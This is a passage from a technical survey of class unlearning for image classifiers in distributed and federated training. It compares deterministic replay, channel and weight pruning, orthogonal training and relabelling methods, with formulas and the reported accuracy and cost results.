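The simplest remedy is to keep the cluster as it was. *Determinism and reproducibility*, AMD's guide to training on its GPUs, advises holding the number of workers, the division of the work and the library versions constant. According to Rhyner and colleagues, Megatron Core, a widely used training library, offers reproducible runs under such conditions that take about 2% longer. Even then, the scheduler of a shared cluster may place the workers on different machines the next time, which changes the order of the sums if the network does the summing. *In-Network Collective Operations* (2026) describes keeping that order the same across jobs as an open research problem. A request to remove a class may also arrive years later, when the GPUs are gone. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) does not guarantee identical results across releases of the library or types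 of hardware.

An operator can instead prescribe an order of addition that doesn't depend on the machines. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) did this for a 1.6-billion-parameter language model trained on 48 GPUs in six machines. Anyone can repeat a single step of that run on one device, even an ordinary processor, and obtain the same bits. The device computes the workers' gradients one after another, adds those from the same machine in a fixed order, and then combines the six machines' results in the same pairs as the cluster did. This is the closest existing demonstration of replay across workers, but Donaghy and colleagues built it for auditing and repeated the original steps without deleting any data. Their training ran 5.2 times slower than an ordinary PyTorch version on all six machines, and up to 6.8 times slower on fewer.

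The remaining option is to avoid rounding inside the sums, because exact sums are the same in any order. Rhyner and colleagues' system, CertiSum, does this for training with 4-bit numbers. These have so few digits that the hardware's usual 32-bit sums are often exact, and the system recomputes the sums that aren't. Over 200 steps with an 8-billion-parameter model, the results were identical across different numbers of workers and across AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. Each step took 12% to 77% longer than in ordinary 4-bit training. Image classifiers usually train with 16- or 32-bit numbers, for which exact sums take much more computation.

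EasyScale, a system with lower overhead that Rhyner and colleagues include in their comparison, may suit them better. If all the GPUs are the same type, it can reproduce a run when the number of GPUs changes, with less than 1% extra time. With mixed types, the overhead on image networks was 236%.

### Random numbers and batch boundaries

Image training uses random numbers to crop and flip pictures. If the program takes them from one running sequence, leaving out a picture of a truck changes the random numbers used for every later picture. Donaghy and colleagues compute each random number directly from the seed and a position, so a gap at one position doesn't change the numbers at the others. Logging a seed for each microbatch and replacing the removed pictures with dummies serves the same purpose.

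The boundaries between batches must also stay the same. If the retained pictures moved up to fill the gaps, every later batch would differ from the one in the log. Ordinary data loaders create a similar problem when the number of workers changes, because each worker shuffles its own part of the data. OPEN-1B instead puts the data in one numbered sequence. With $R$ workers, portion $m$ goes to worker $m \bmod R$, so changing $R$ changes which worker processes a portion but not the step in which it appears.

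Dummies work less well for pictures than for text. Many image classifiers, including ResNet-18, use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network by their average and spread over the pictures on the same worker. A blank picture with weight zero adds nothing to the error but still shifts that average for the other pictures. This brings back no information about trucks but could make the classifier worse. An image version of replay should probably leave the slots empty.

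With batch normalisation, the assignment of pictures to workers also affects more than rounding. The network keeps running averages for use after training, and the library copies these averages from one worker to all the others (PyTorch's *Distributed Data Parallel*, 2026). A replay must therefore give that worker the same pictures as before, except the trucks.

### When a batch loses examples

Removing trucks can also distort the averaging of gradients. If two workers have four pictures each and three of the first worker's pictures are trucks, the deletion leaves the first worker with one picture and the second with four. If each worker then averages its own gradients and the all-reduce averages the two results, the first worker's picture gets a weight of 1/2 and each of the other four gets 1/8. On a single machine, each of the five would get a weight of 1/5.

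To avoid this, each worker adds up its gradients without dividing, and the program divides the total across workers by a single number. That number can be the original batch size, which leaves every retained picture with its old weight, or the number of pictures left, which raises the weights slightly. Each choice defines a different reference run, so the replay and the run that checks it must use the same divisor. According to the PyTorch documentation, the library averages gradients over workers, so with $M$ workers a summed gradient comes out $M$ times too small, and the program has to multiply it by $M$.

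If labels are heavily skewed between workers, one worker's portion may contain only trucks. Its average without them would be zero divided by zero. The worker has to send zeros instead, because the others would wait for its gradient if it skipped the step.

### When the class first appears

The experiments with trace-preserving replay did not involve a class, but the cost of removing one is easy to estimate. Replay can skip only the steps before the class first appears. If a share $p$ of the examples belongs to the class and batches of size $B$ are drawn at random from a large dataset, then

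$$P(\text{a batch contains the class}) = 1-(1-p)^B$$

and the average step of the first appearance is one divided by this probability. With batches of 256:

| Share of the data | Chance that the first batch contains the class | First appearance, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | all but certain | step 1 |
| 1 in 200 (one face among 200) | 72% | step 1.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 (an ImageNet class) | 23% | step 4.4 |
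| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | step 3,907 |

If trucks make up a tenth of the data, the chance that the first batch of 256 pictures has none is $0.9^{256}$, or about two in a trillion. The only usable checkpoint is then the starting state, and replay means repeating the full run. Splitting the batch among eight workers doesn't change this. A worker with 32 pictures has no trucks in about one step out of 29, but the all-reduce still gives it gradients from the other workers' trucks.

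The last row looks better, but whether 3,900 steps are a useful saving depends on the length of the run. Suppose the dataset has $n$ examples of the class in random places and the run makes $E$ passes through the data. The share of the run that replay can skip is then, on average,

$$\frac{1}{E\,(n+1)}$$

Replay can skip only the steps before the class first appears. For a class with 100 examples in a shuffled dataset of 100 million, that is about 1% of the steps in a single pass. Image classifiers often train for dozens of passes. With 90 passes, replay would skip only half a pass on average, or 0.6% of the run, even for a class with a single picture.

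Leaving out the trucks shortens each step by around 3%, rather than a tenth, because all workers wait for the slowest. Among eight workers with 32 pictures each, the one with the fewest trucks usually loses only about one picture. If dummies fill the gaps, each step takes as long as before.

Replay saves much time only when the class entered training late. If an operator added a class in the last fifth of training, restarting from a checkpoint saved just before that point means repeating at most a fifth of the run. Putting a class last on purpose would change how the network learns, as Mahi and colleagues found when they had to mix earlier classes back into later slices.

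### What exactness buys

For an ordinary class, then, the alternative to replay is plain retraining, which takes about as long, needs no log and is also exact. Determinism adds overhead to both the original run and the replay. An overhead of 2% is minor, but at OPEN-1B's factor of five, the two runs together would use as much compute as ten ordinary ones.

In return, the operator gets a result that others can check. Two ordinary retraining runs end with different parameters, so comparing them can't show whether a few trucks were left in the training data. With replay, a second run from the same log must produce exactly the same parameters, bit for bit. Donaghy and colleagues publish a fingerprint of the model for every step and let different people each verify a few steps. An auditor with access to the retained data could check a replayed run in the same way, without repeating all of it.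 The fingerprints alone don't protect against an operator who alters the log and recomputes them.

Replay also produces a single corrected state that the operator can send to all the workers, which can then compare fingerprints to confirm that they hold the same model. If training is to continue, the operator has to send the optimiser's running averages from the replay along with the parameters, because the old averages still contain gradients from trucks.

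The broadcast reaches only the workers in that job. Old checkpoints and backups contain the class until someone deletes them, and so does any model that a hospital or company has already fine-tuned from the old parameters. The operator could replay that fine-tuning from the corrected parameters, but only if the model's owner had also kept a log. In a federation, both replay and retraining require the original clients to be available, and for replay they must also still have the data they had at the time.

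## Pruning the channels that recognise the class

Many operators will not have set up sharding or replay before someone asks them to remove a class. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Unlearning via Class-Discriminative Pruning*, instead start from a model that clients have already trained in the ordinary way. They delete the channels that respond most specifically to the forget class, then have the clients repair the remaining network in recovery rounds. Research on removing a class from federated models largely begins with this method, and several later methods differ from it mainly in which parameters they change. All of these methods are approximate, so the evidence for them is experimental.

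### What a channel responds to

Image classifiers such as ResNet-18 consist mostly of convolutional layers. Each layer has a set of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image or the previous layer's output and respond wherever a certain pattern appears. The map of one filter's responses is called a channel. Channels in early layers tend to detect edges and textures, while those in later layers tend to detect parts of objects.

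Wang and colleagues examined the thirteenth convolutional layer of VGG-16, an older classifier, trained on ImageNet. Channel 52 responded to heads and channel 127 to lettering. Lettering helps to recognise an airliner or a digital watch, but channel 127 was mostly inactive for cats and dogs. If a channel responded only to trucks, deleting it would remove part of the model's ability to recognise trucks without affecting the other classes. Few channels are that specific, so the server needs to score how strongly each channel is tied to the class being removed.

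### Scoring the channels

Each participating client runs its images through the model. For every channel, it sets negative responses to zero and averages over all positions in the image, which gives one number per image and channel. It then averages these numbers over its images of each class. The client uploads one table per layer, with a row for each class and a column for each channel, and the server averages the clients' tables. Let $A_{u,j}$ be the averaged activation of channel $j$ on class $u$.

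The server then applies TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a formula from text search that finds the words most typical of a document. A word scores high if it is frequent in that document and rare in the others. Here the channels take the place of words and the classes take the place of documents. For the forget class $c$, the score of channel $j$ is

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{A_{c,j}}{\sum_i A_{c,i}} \times \log\frac{1+|U|}{1+n_j}$$

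where $|U|$ is the number of classes and $n_j$ is the number of classes on which channel $j$ is at least as active as the average channel in its layer. The fraction is the term frequency (TF), and the logarithm is the inverse document frequency (IDF).

Take an invented layer with three channels and a model with three classes, from which the operator wants to remove trucks:

| | Wheels | Fur | Outlines | Average |
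|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on trucks | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Activation on cars | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Activation on cats | 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Classes at or above their average ($n_j$) | 2 | 1 | 3 | |
| TF for trucks | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | |
| IDF | log(4/3) = 0.29 | log(4/2) = 0.69 | log(4/4) = 0 | |
| Score | 0.115 | 0.069 | 0 | |

Trucks activate the outline channel more than any other channel, but so do the other classes, so its score is zero. The wheel channel has the highest score, so the server prunes it, although cars need it just as much. The server would have pruned the same channel if asked to remove cars. A real layer has dozens or hundreds of channels, and one may respond only to cargo beds. If trucks activated that channel as strongly as the wheel channel, it would score 0.28 and the server would prune it first.

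The server prunes a fixed share of the channels in several layers at once. Wang and colleagues used 5% for ResNets on CIFAR-10 and 10% or 15% in their other tests. To remove two classes, the server prunes for one and then the other. The clients download the pruned model and resume federated averaging on the retained data.

### Who has to take part, and what the tables reveal

Scoring requires pictures of the forget class, so clients must compute their tables before they delete those pictures. Wang and colleagues argue that only a small group of clients needs to be online, as long as some of them hold the class, because pictures of one class produce similar activations wherever they are stored. A client without truck pictures can fill its truck row with zeros, because this shrinks all the averages in that row by the same factor and changes neither the TF nor the comparison with the row's average.

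The tables are small. ResNet-18 has about 4,800 channels, so with ten classes a client uploads 48,000 numbers, or 0.2 MB, compared with 45 MB for the model itself.

The pictures never leave the client, but the tables still reveal something about them. The server can infer from a filled row that the client holds that class, which in a face-recognition model means that the client has photographs of a particular person. If a client has only one picture of a class, the row for that class contains that picture's exact activations. The server needs only the average over clients, so an encryption scheme that reveals only the sum would solve most of this problem.

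The server prunes one model and sends it to every client, so all clients that download it have the same pruned model. A client that misses the download may still send updates based on the old model. If the server removed the channels, those updates no longer fit the pruned model's shape. If it only set the channels to zero, an old update could make their weights nonzero again. The server therefore has to reject updates that started from the unpruned model.

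Data-parallel workers could combine their tables in a single all-reduce, prune one replica and broadcast the result. Wang and colleagues concede that their method loses much of its advantage when one party can read all the data, because that party has more accurate ways to remove a class.

### Accuracy and speed on even and skewed splits

Wang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, of which 25 took part in each round, and removed the last class of each collection. In CIFAR-10 that class is trucks. The table gives retained accuracy in per cent for some of their networks:

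| Network and data | Before | After pruning | After recovery | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 83.33 | 20.79 | 86.40 | 86.33 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 84.02 | 11.11 | 86.42 | 86.38 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 84.38 | 17.79 | 89.20 | 89.30 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 50.01 | 5.38 | 57.17 | 57.11 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 50.34 | 1.46 | 59.72 | 59.57 |

Forget accuracy was between 44% and 93% before pruning and zero at every later stage. After recovery, the models match the retrained ones to within 0.2 percentage points. The comparison with the original models is less useful because the originals had probably not finished training. On CIFAR-100, both the recovered and the retrained models gain at least seven points over the originals, far more than removing one class in a hundred would explain.

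After pruning, ResNet-56 scores 11.11% on the nine equally sized classes other than "truck". A model that gave every picture the same one of those nine labels would get exactly that score, and its forget accuracy would be zero. The collapse shows only that pruning removed important channels, although Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that pruning removed the right ones. The finished model's forget accuracy of zero therefore results from both pruning and more than a hundred recovery rounds without trucks.

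Measured in rounds, recovery with an even split was 8.9 to 11 times as fast as retraining for ResNets on CIFAR-10 and 7.9 to 9.1 times as fast for VGG networks. On CIFAR-100, the factors were 9.9 and 8.4. Removing two CIFAR-10 classes together was 8.7 to 10.6 times as fast as retraining.

To create label skew, they divided the clients into as many groups as there are classes and sent each picture to its own class's group with probability $q$. At $q = 1$, every client holds a single class. These tests used ResNet-20 and a different training schedule:

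| Data | $q$ | Recovery rounds | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.10 (even) | 113 | 80.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.45 | 135 | 74.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 181 | 66.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.01 (even) | 110 | 50.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.35 | 163 | 46.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 235 | 39.45% |

Accuracy on the removed class was zero throughout. With strong skew, recovery took 60% longer on CIFAR-10 and more than twice as long on CIFAR-100. The speed-up over retraining is known only for even splits, because there are no retraining runs for the skewed ones. The skewed runs are instead compared with the Fisher method, which adds the most noise to the parameters that matter least to the retained data. On CIFAR-10, the Fisher method took 610 to 1,110 rounds, and the resulting models still recognised 19% to 29% of the trucks. Its retained accuracy fell with skew by about as much as it did with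 pruning, which suggests that the skew caused the loss rather than the pruning.

Pruning takes one exchange between clients and server, and recovery takes almost all the time. Phones that complete five rounds a day would need more than three weeks for 113 rounds.

### When classes share channels

Xu and colleagues object that pruning erases information about the retained classes along with the forget class, as pruning the wheel channel in the example does for cars. Deleting a twentieth of ResNet-20's channels did cut its accuracy on the retained classes from 83% to 21%, but the damage was temporary, as the figures after recovery show. The objection is therefore mainly about the number of recovery rounds, and it matters most where clients can't run many.

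Their alternative keeps the channels and retrains them. They switch off one channel at a time and measure how much worse the model becomes at recognising the forget class. Then they fine-tune only the parameters in the most influential channels, using forget-class pictures with randomly chosen wrong labels to speed up the forgetting. In the decentralised version, the clients do this work, and communication is reduced because only the selected parameters change. In the centralised version, the server does the fine-tuning itself, which suits cases where it has a few samples resembling the clients' data.

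A drawback of the wrong labels is that they push the model's predictions for trucks towards an even spread over the other classes, whereas the retrained reference would probably predict "car" most of the time.

A third group, Kundalwal, Mamta and colleagues (2026), provides the best comparison of the two approaches. *Federated Model Synchronization for Diagnostic Redefinition through a Novel Selective Parameter Unlearning* deals with hospitals that train a classifier together and later have to drop a diagnostic category because medical guidelines have changed. The group tested on PathMNIST, which has 107,180 images of nine types of colorectal tissue, and removed the type "debris". Before the removal, the classifier's accuracy was 84.6% on debris and 85.9% on the other eight types.

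| What the clients changed | Forget accuracy | Retained accuracy | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole layer, set to zero | 0.0% | 43.4% | 1 |
| Channels pruned by TF-IDF | 2.8% | 86.0% | 5 |
| Influential channels, fine-tuned as in Xu and colleagues | 3.1% | 87.6% | 4 |
| The most influential 1% of single weights, set to zero | 1.1% | 88.8% | 1 |
| A random 1% of weights, set to zero | 23.3% | 71.1% | 1 |

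Fine-tuning the channels left retained accuracy 1.6 points higher than pruning them did and took one fewer round, with about the same forgetting. This weakly supports the objection. The row for single weights shows the method that Kundalwal and colleagues propose, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. The random-weight control shows that the choice of weights matters.

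### Single weights, and a client without the class

Kundalwal and colleagues reason that a channel is too coarse a unit, since some of its weights serve the forget class and others don't. Each client therefore scores every weight $\theta_j$ on its own forget-class pictures:

$$\hat\phi_j = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left|\frac{\partial L_r}{\partial \theta_j}\,\theta_j\right|$$

The derivative measures how fast the error $L_r$ changes with the weight. Multiplying it by the weight estimates how much the error would change if the weight became zero. The client repeats this $R$ times, each time with a random selection of the other weights switched off. This imitates the Shapley value, which in game theory is each player's average contribution over all possible teams.

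Each client sets the top 1% of weights to zero, fine-tunes for five passes over its retained data and sends the result to the server, which takes an unweighted average of all the results. Each client chooses which weights to prune rather than using a shared list.

A client that has never held the class can't compute these scores, so it skips the pruning and only fine-tunes. Kundalwal and colleagues tested this with ten clients, one of which had no debris images, while the other nine had strongly skewed data (α = 0.1). The averaged model's forget accuracy fell from 84.6% to 1.9%, and its retained accuracy rose from 85.9% to 88.1%. In a companion test, one client had only debris images, so it pruned but had nothing to fine-tune on, and forget accuracy fell to 1.2%.

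Averaging explains why one client without the class does so little harm. If nine clients set a weight to zero and the tenth keeps it, the average is a tenth of the original value. The client without the class then downloads the averaged model and has the same corrected copy as everyone else. Averaging undoes much more of the pruning when the class is rare. If only one client in ten held debris, only that client would prune, and the average would keep nine tenths of each pruned weight. Jeong and colleagues describe this dilution, and a result with only one client lacking the class doesn't show whether the method works when most clients lack it.

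The whole procedure took one round of about 28 minutes. Channel pruning took about 73 minutes over four rounds, and retraining took 100 rounds of 13 minutes each, or nearly 22 hours. Kundalwal and colleagues estimated that scoring would add only 20% to the time of an ordinary round, but the measured round was considerably slower than that.

The results are weaker where classes look alike. For a collection of chest X-rays with four classes, they are given as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a class that the model finds with the share of its answers for that class that are right. Removal cut the score on the forget class from about 0.9 to between 0.25 and 0.34, depending on the class, while retraining cut it to zero. TF-IDF pruning left 0.32 to 0.38. All the methods in that comparison except retraining left the model partly able to recognise the disease it was supposed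 to have forgotten.

Pruning more weights can reduce accuracy on the retained classes more than on the forgotten ones. In a test that removed two tissue types at once, muscle and stroma, zeroing 1% of the weights left a forget accuracy of 3.15% and a retained accuracy of 86.75%. Zeroing 2% lowered forget accuracy by about one more point, to 1.94%, and retained accuracy by more than four, to 82.32%.

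### Resetting what the retained data don't use

An operator can also start from the retained classes and look for weights they don't need. In FedMemPrune, the method in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026), clients compute gradients on their retained data, and the server averages them and picks the weights with the smallest average gradients. The server resets these weights to random values, as at the start of training, and the clients then fine-tune the model on retained data.

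Pruning this way requires no images of the forget class, so it still works after the clients have deleted them. A client that never had such images is as useful as one that did, and no client has to send the server a table of its classes.

FedMemPrune is designed for clients that leave a federation, and an experiment on that task supports its choice of weights. The experiment reset about 5% of the parameters without fine-tuning and tested the model on the departing client's pictures. Resetting the weights most important for those pictures reduced accuracy to between 19% and 29% on all of them. Resetting the weights least important to the other clients reduced it to 30% on the pictures the model had memorised most, but only to 52% on the more typical ones. These weights therefore seem to hold more of what is peculiar to the departing client's data.

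In the class-removal test on CIFAR-10, where resetting 20% of the weights was enough, the ten clients deleted class 0, which is aeroplanes. Forget accuracy was zero in every case:

| Split | Test accuracy, FedMemPrune | Test accuracy, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 68.45% | 67.52% |
| Skewed (α = 0.5) | 71.32% | 68.44% |

Retraining reached about 75% in the same work when all ten classes stayed, and nine tenths of that is 67.5%, so the test set probably still contained aeroplanes. FedMemPrune was three times as fast as retraining. Wang and colleagues report a larger speed-up, but the two set-ups are too different to rank the methods. The aim is to match the retrained model, so a lead of one to three points over it does not mean better forgetting.

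Small gradients may not identify the right weights. A weight's gradient measures how much the loss on the retained data would change if the weight changed slightly. Near the end of training, it can be small because the weight is already close to its best value, even if the model depends on that weight heavily. Some of the 20% may therefore be weights that the retained classes need, and the recovery rounds would have to rebuild them.

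### Training channels to be separable

All these methods prune whatever channels training produced. In *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning*, Gong, Yang and Tang (2025) change the training so that the channels overlap less. They developed the method for a single machine, and *FedOrtho* (2026) extends it to federated averaging. The method lacks the main convenience of pruning, because an operator can't fully apply it to a model that already exists.

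The idea is to add a penalty to the usual training error $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda\,\lVert WW^{\top} - I\rVert_F$$

Each row of $W$ lists the weights of one filter. The entries of $WW^{\top}$ compare the filters in pairs, and an entry is zero when its two filters are orthogonal, that is, at right angles. The identity matrix $I$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ measures the total deviation of $WW^{\top}$ from $I$. The factor $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

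In the federated version, the penalty applies only to the deep layers. Early layers detect edges and textures that all classes share, and penalising the early or middle layers did little to make the deep features more distinct.

To remove a class, Gong and colleagues take each channel's strongest response in a picture and compare its average on the forget class with its average on the retained classes. With the numbers from the example, the wheel channel would score 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, outlines 0 and fur −2. They then weaken the top-scoring filters instead of deleting them. If they select $N$ filters, the one ranked $k$ keeps the share

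$$1 - \max\!\left(s,\; 1-\frac{k}{N}\right)$$

of its weights' size, where $s$ is a minimum reduction. With ten filters, the highest-ranked keeps 10%, the next 20%, and so on. This leaves something for fine-tuning to build on if a filter turns out to matter to other classes.

*FedOrtho* includes a proof that orthogonal filters lead to separate features. Its central step bounds the covariance of two filters' responses, which measures how far they rise and fall together:

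$$|\mathrm{Cov}(f_i, f_j)| \le \varepsilon + (1+\varepsilon)\,\eta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the remaining deviation from orthogonality, and $\eta$ measures how far the inputs are from being uncorrelated. Training can make $\varepsilon$ small, but the proof assumes that $\eta$ is small after batch normalisation. That is a strong assumption, because batch normalisation does not remove correlations between neighbouring points in an image. Even perfectly uncorrelated channels need not belong to separate classes, since a filter for wheels can be orthogonal to all the others and still respond to both trucks and cars.

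The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. *FedOrtho* trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 100 clients, a tenth of them in each of 1,000 rounds, and removed one class. Each cell gives forget accuracy and then retained accuracy:

| Split | Retrained | Fine-tuning without pruning | FedOrtho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0% / 49.57% | 3.86% / 50.23% | 0% / 48.91% |
| α = 0.6 | 0% / 46.91% | 4.93% / 47.45% | 0% / 46.13% |
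| α = 0.3 | 0% / 44.35% | 6.75% / 45.19% | 0% / 43.62% |

FedOrtho stays 0.7 to 0.8 points below retraining on every split, so skew doesn't widen the gap. On a single machine, the pruning step took 0.11 seconds for the same network and data, while retraining took about an hour and a half. In a federation, the pruning time is negligible compared with the time for the recovery rounds.

The middle column is a control that Wang and colleagues did not report. Fine-tuning without the class, and without any pruning, already removes most of the model's ability to recognise it. Pruning removes only the last four to seven points of accuracy on the class. It probably has a larger effect than accuracy shows, since a membership inference attack succeeded 85% to 89% of the time against the fine-tuned models, 73% to 77% against the retrained ones, and 49% to 63% against FedOrtho. *FedOrtho* counts this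 as better privacy, but it also means that its models differ from the retrained ones they are meant to match.

The effect of fine-tuning depends on how long it runs. In the medical study, one round of fine-tuning without pruning lowered the F1 score for debris only from 0.85 to 0.83. Pruning therefore helps most when clients can take part in just a few rounds.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Transformers, which now handle many image tasks, have no convolutional channels in their main layers, and both *FedOrtho* and Kundalwal and colleagues leave them to future work. Scores for single weights should be easier to apply to transformers than scores for channels, because any network trained with gradients has weights to score.

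## Teaching every client the same replacement for the class

An operator can overwrite the class without pruning the network. The clients temporarily keep their pictures of the class, relabel them, and train until the model predicts the new labels. In a data-parallel job, the operator relabels the shared dataset once, but in a federation each client relabels its own pictures, and clients that choose different labels can undo one another's training.

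Suppose the forget class is cats. For a certain picture of a cat, the model computes a score of 5 for "cat" and 1 each for "dog" and "truck", and the highest score decides the answer. Two clients of equal weight train for one round. Client A relabels its cats as dogs, and client B relabels its cats as trucks:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 1 | 1 | cat |
| Client A | 3 | 4 | 1 | dog |
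| Client B | 3 | 1 | 4 | truck |
| Average of A and B | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | cat |
| Average if both choose dog | 3 | 4 | 1 | dog |

Each client's own model no longer predicts "cat", but the averaged model still does. Both clients lowered the score for "cat" by 2, so the averaged score is also 2 lower. Each client also raised the score for a different replacement class by 3, and averaging halves each of those increases to 1.5.

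If the rounds continue, the model will probably end up giving "dog" and "truck" about half the probability each, so in this example the disagreement only adds rounds. The scores average this neatly only if the clients change just the last layer. If they also change the hidden layers, the effect is harder to predict.

### Labels from untrained networks

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Class-wise Federated Unlearning*, use replacement labels that contain no information about the class. Their method, FedAF, could have used a uniform label, which gives each of ten classes a probability of 10%, or a random one. They found both hard for the model to learn, so they take the labels from untrained networks instead. The client creates $Q = 10$ copies of the model with random parameters, runs each picture $x$ through all of them, and averages the resulting probabilities:

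$$\hat y = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q} f_{\theta_i}(x)$$

These copies serve as teachers, and the trained model is the student that learns to imitate them. The teachers contain no learned information about cats, but the picture determines their outputs in a way that a network of the same design can reproduce.

An untrained network may happen to favour the true class. FedAF therefore multiplies the probability of that class by a factor σ between 0 and 1, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. If the true class is "cat" and the teachers' average probabilities are 0.40 for "cat", 0.35 for "dog" and 0.25 for "truck", a σ of 0.5 changes them to 0.25, 0.44 and 0.31.

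Li and colleagues compared the kinds of label by training on the retained data and the relabelled pictures together. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the other classes was around 90% or higher with every kind of label. Uniform and random labels often left the model able to recognise the forget class, while the corrected teacher labels made accuracy on it low for every class tested. Li and colleagues attribute this to how easily the model learns each label. A simpler explanation is that the corrected label ranks the true class below others, while a uniform label gives it the same probability as any other, so a small remnant of what the model learned before can put it narrowly ahead.

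### Protecting the other classes

Training on nothing but relabelled cats would soon damage the rest of the classifier. The client could train on its retained data as well, but FedAF saves that computation with a penalty known as elastic weight consolidation, which makes it costly to change parameters that the client's data depend on:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \hat J(\theta-\theta^*)\rVert^2$$

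$L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the forget-class pictures with their new labels, $L_{\text{old}}$ is the error with their original labels, and $\theta^*$ are the trained parameters. The matrix $\hat J$ is a compressed record of how strongly each parameter affects the results on the client's examples. If one parameter has an importance of 100 and another an importance of 1, moving the first by 0.1 is penalized as much as moving the second by 1.

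The client's training aims for a low error on the retained data, which equals the error on all its data minus $L_{\text{old}}$. The formula substitutes a quadratic approximation for the error on all its data, which works near $\theta^*$ because the gradient is about zero once training has finished. Because it subtracts $L_{\text{old}}$, FedAF also uses gradient ascent, which raises the error on the original labels.

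The assumption that the gradient is near zero is doubtful in a federation. The final model is a compromise between clients, so under strong label skew the gradient on a single client's data may be far from zero.

Li and colleagues tested FedAF with four clients. One client forgets its own pictures of a class, while the other three keep theirs, so this is strictly sample removal. They stamped a small pattern, or trigger, on the pictures to be forgotten and changed their labels to a random other class. Then they counted how often the trigger still produced the false label. These are the averages over the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with the running time for one class:

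| | Trigger still works | Test accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 73.6% | 82.0% | |
| Retrained | 0.5% | 81.0% | 891 s |
| FedAF | 1.6% | 80.4% | 9 s |
| FedAF without the penalty | 1.7% | 28.3% | |
| Channel pruning | 58.4% | 72.9% | 34 s |

The penalty is necessary. FedAF did less well on handwritten digits, averaging 92.1% accuracy against 96.6% for retraining. Removing three CIFAR-10 classes one after another caused no further loss.

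The test accuracy is so close to the original that the model probably still recognises the class, as it should when three clients keep their examples. The experiment therefore shows that FedAF can remove one client's trigger, but it is weak evidence about removing a class from every client. It is also a poor test of pruning, because pruning looks for channels typical of the class, and the trigger makes the model predict a different class.

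To remove the whole class, every client that holds pictures of it would have to relabel them. If each client drew its own untrained teachers, the targets would differ from client to client. The server could prevent this by sending every client the same random seed, which would produce the same ten teachers. Li and colleagues did not try this. They acknowledge that a single client's correction has less weight as the federation grows, and that the method fails if the original pictures are no longer available.

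### Voting on a destination

Guo, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Forgetting Through Transforming*, choose a replacement with a meaning. They looked at where a classifier retrained without cars places pictures of cars, and found most of them among the trucks and some among the aeroplanes. Their method, FUCRT, therefore moves the forget class into a similar retained class, and the clients agree on this destination before training:

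1. Each client runs its forget-class pictures through the original model and keeps those that the model labels correctly. For each picture, it notes the class with the second-highest probability, and it adds up these probabilities by class.
2. The client nominates the class with the largest total, along with any class whose total comes close to it. A client with too few pictures of the forget class nominates nothing.
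3. The server finds the most common number of nominations per client and selects that many classes, starting with the ones that most clients nominated.
4. During training, each picture gets the label of whichever selected class the model currently considers most likely.

Suppose the forget class is cats, and four clients nominate "dog", "dog", "dog and frog" and "truck". The most common number of nominations per client is one, and "dog" has the most votes, so every client relabels its cats as dogs, including the one that nominated "truck". Each client's vote counts equally, whether it has a hundred cats or ten thousand. The server can also infer from a nomination that the client holds the class, as it can from a filled row in the activation tables used for pruning.

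### Aligning the clients' representations

Two clients can both relabel cats as dogs and still change their hidden layers differently. FUCRT tries to prevent this with contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar internal descriptions for pictures with the same label and different ones for pictures with different labels. To the usual training error with the new labels, it adds a local term, which compares a client's own pictures with one another, and a global term, which compares them with averages from all clients. Each term has its own weight. For picture $i$ in a batch, the local term is

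$$-\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j:\,y_j=y_i}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

where $z_i$ is the list of 512 numbers by which the network describes the picture, $y_i$ is its label, $N_i$ is the number of pictures with that label, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the formula separates close from distant pictures. The product $z_i \cdot z_j$ is large when two descriptions are similar. After relabelling, former cats and real dogs have the same label, so this term draws them together.

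The global term does the same across clients. Each client averages its descriptions for every class and uploads these averages, called prototypes. The server averages the prototypes across clients and sends the results back. Each client then pulls the descriptions of its own pictures towards these common prototypes. A client that never held the forget class relabels nothing but still takes part in the alignment.

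The prototypes add little traffic. For ten classes, they amount to 5,120 numbers per client, about 0.05% of the 11.2 million parameters in the ResNet-18 that Guo and colleagues used.

### Accuracy and cost under label skew

Guo and colleagues simulated 20 clients, all of which took part in every round, and removed a tenth of the classes from four image collections. Fashion-MNIST shows ten kinds of clothing, and EuroSAT consists of satellite photographs. Each cell of the table gives forget accuracy and then retained accuracy, in per cent, for skewed data (α = 0.5):

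| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.8 / 86.1 | 75.5 / 75.7 | 98.9 / 86.6 | 87.6 / 84.4 |
| Retrained | 0 / 85.4 | 0 / 77.0 | 0 / 87.5 | 0 / 86.7 |
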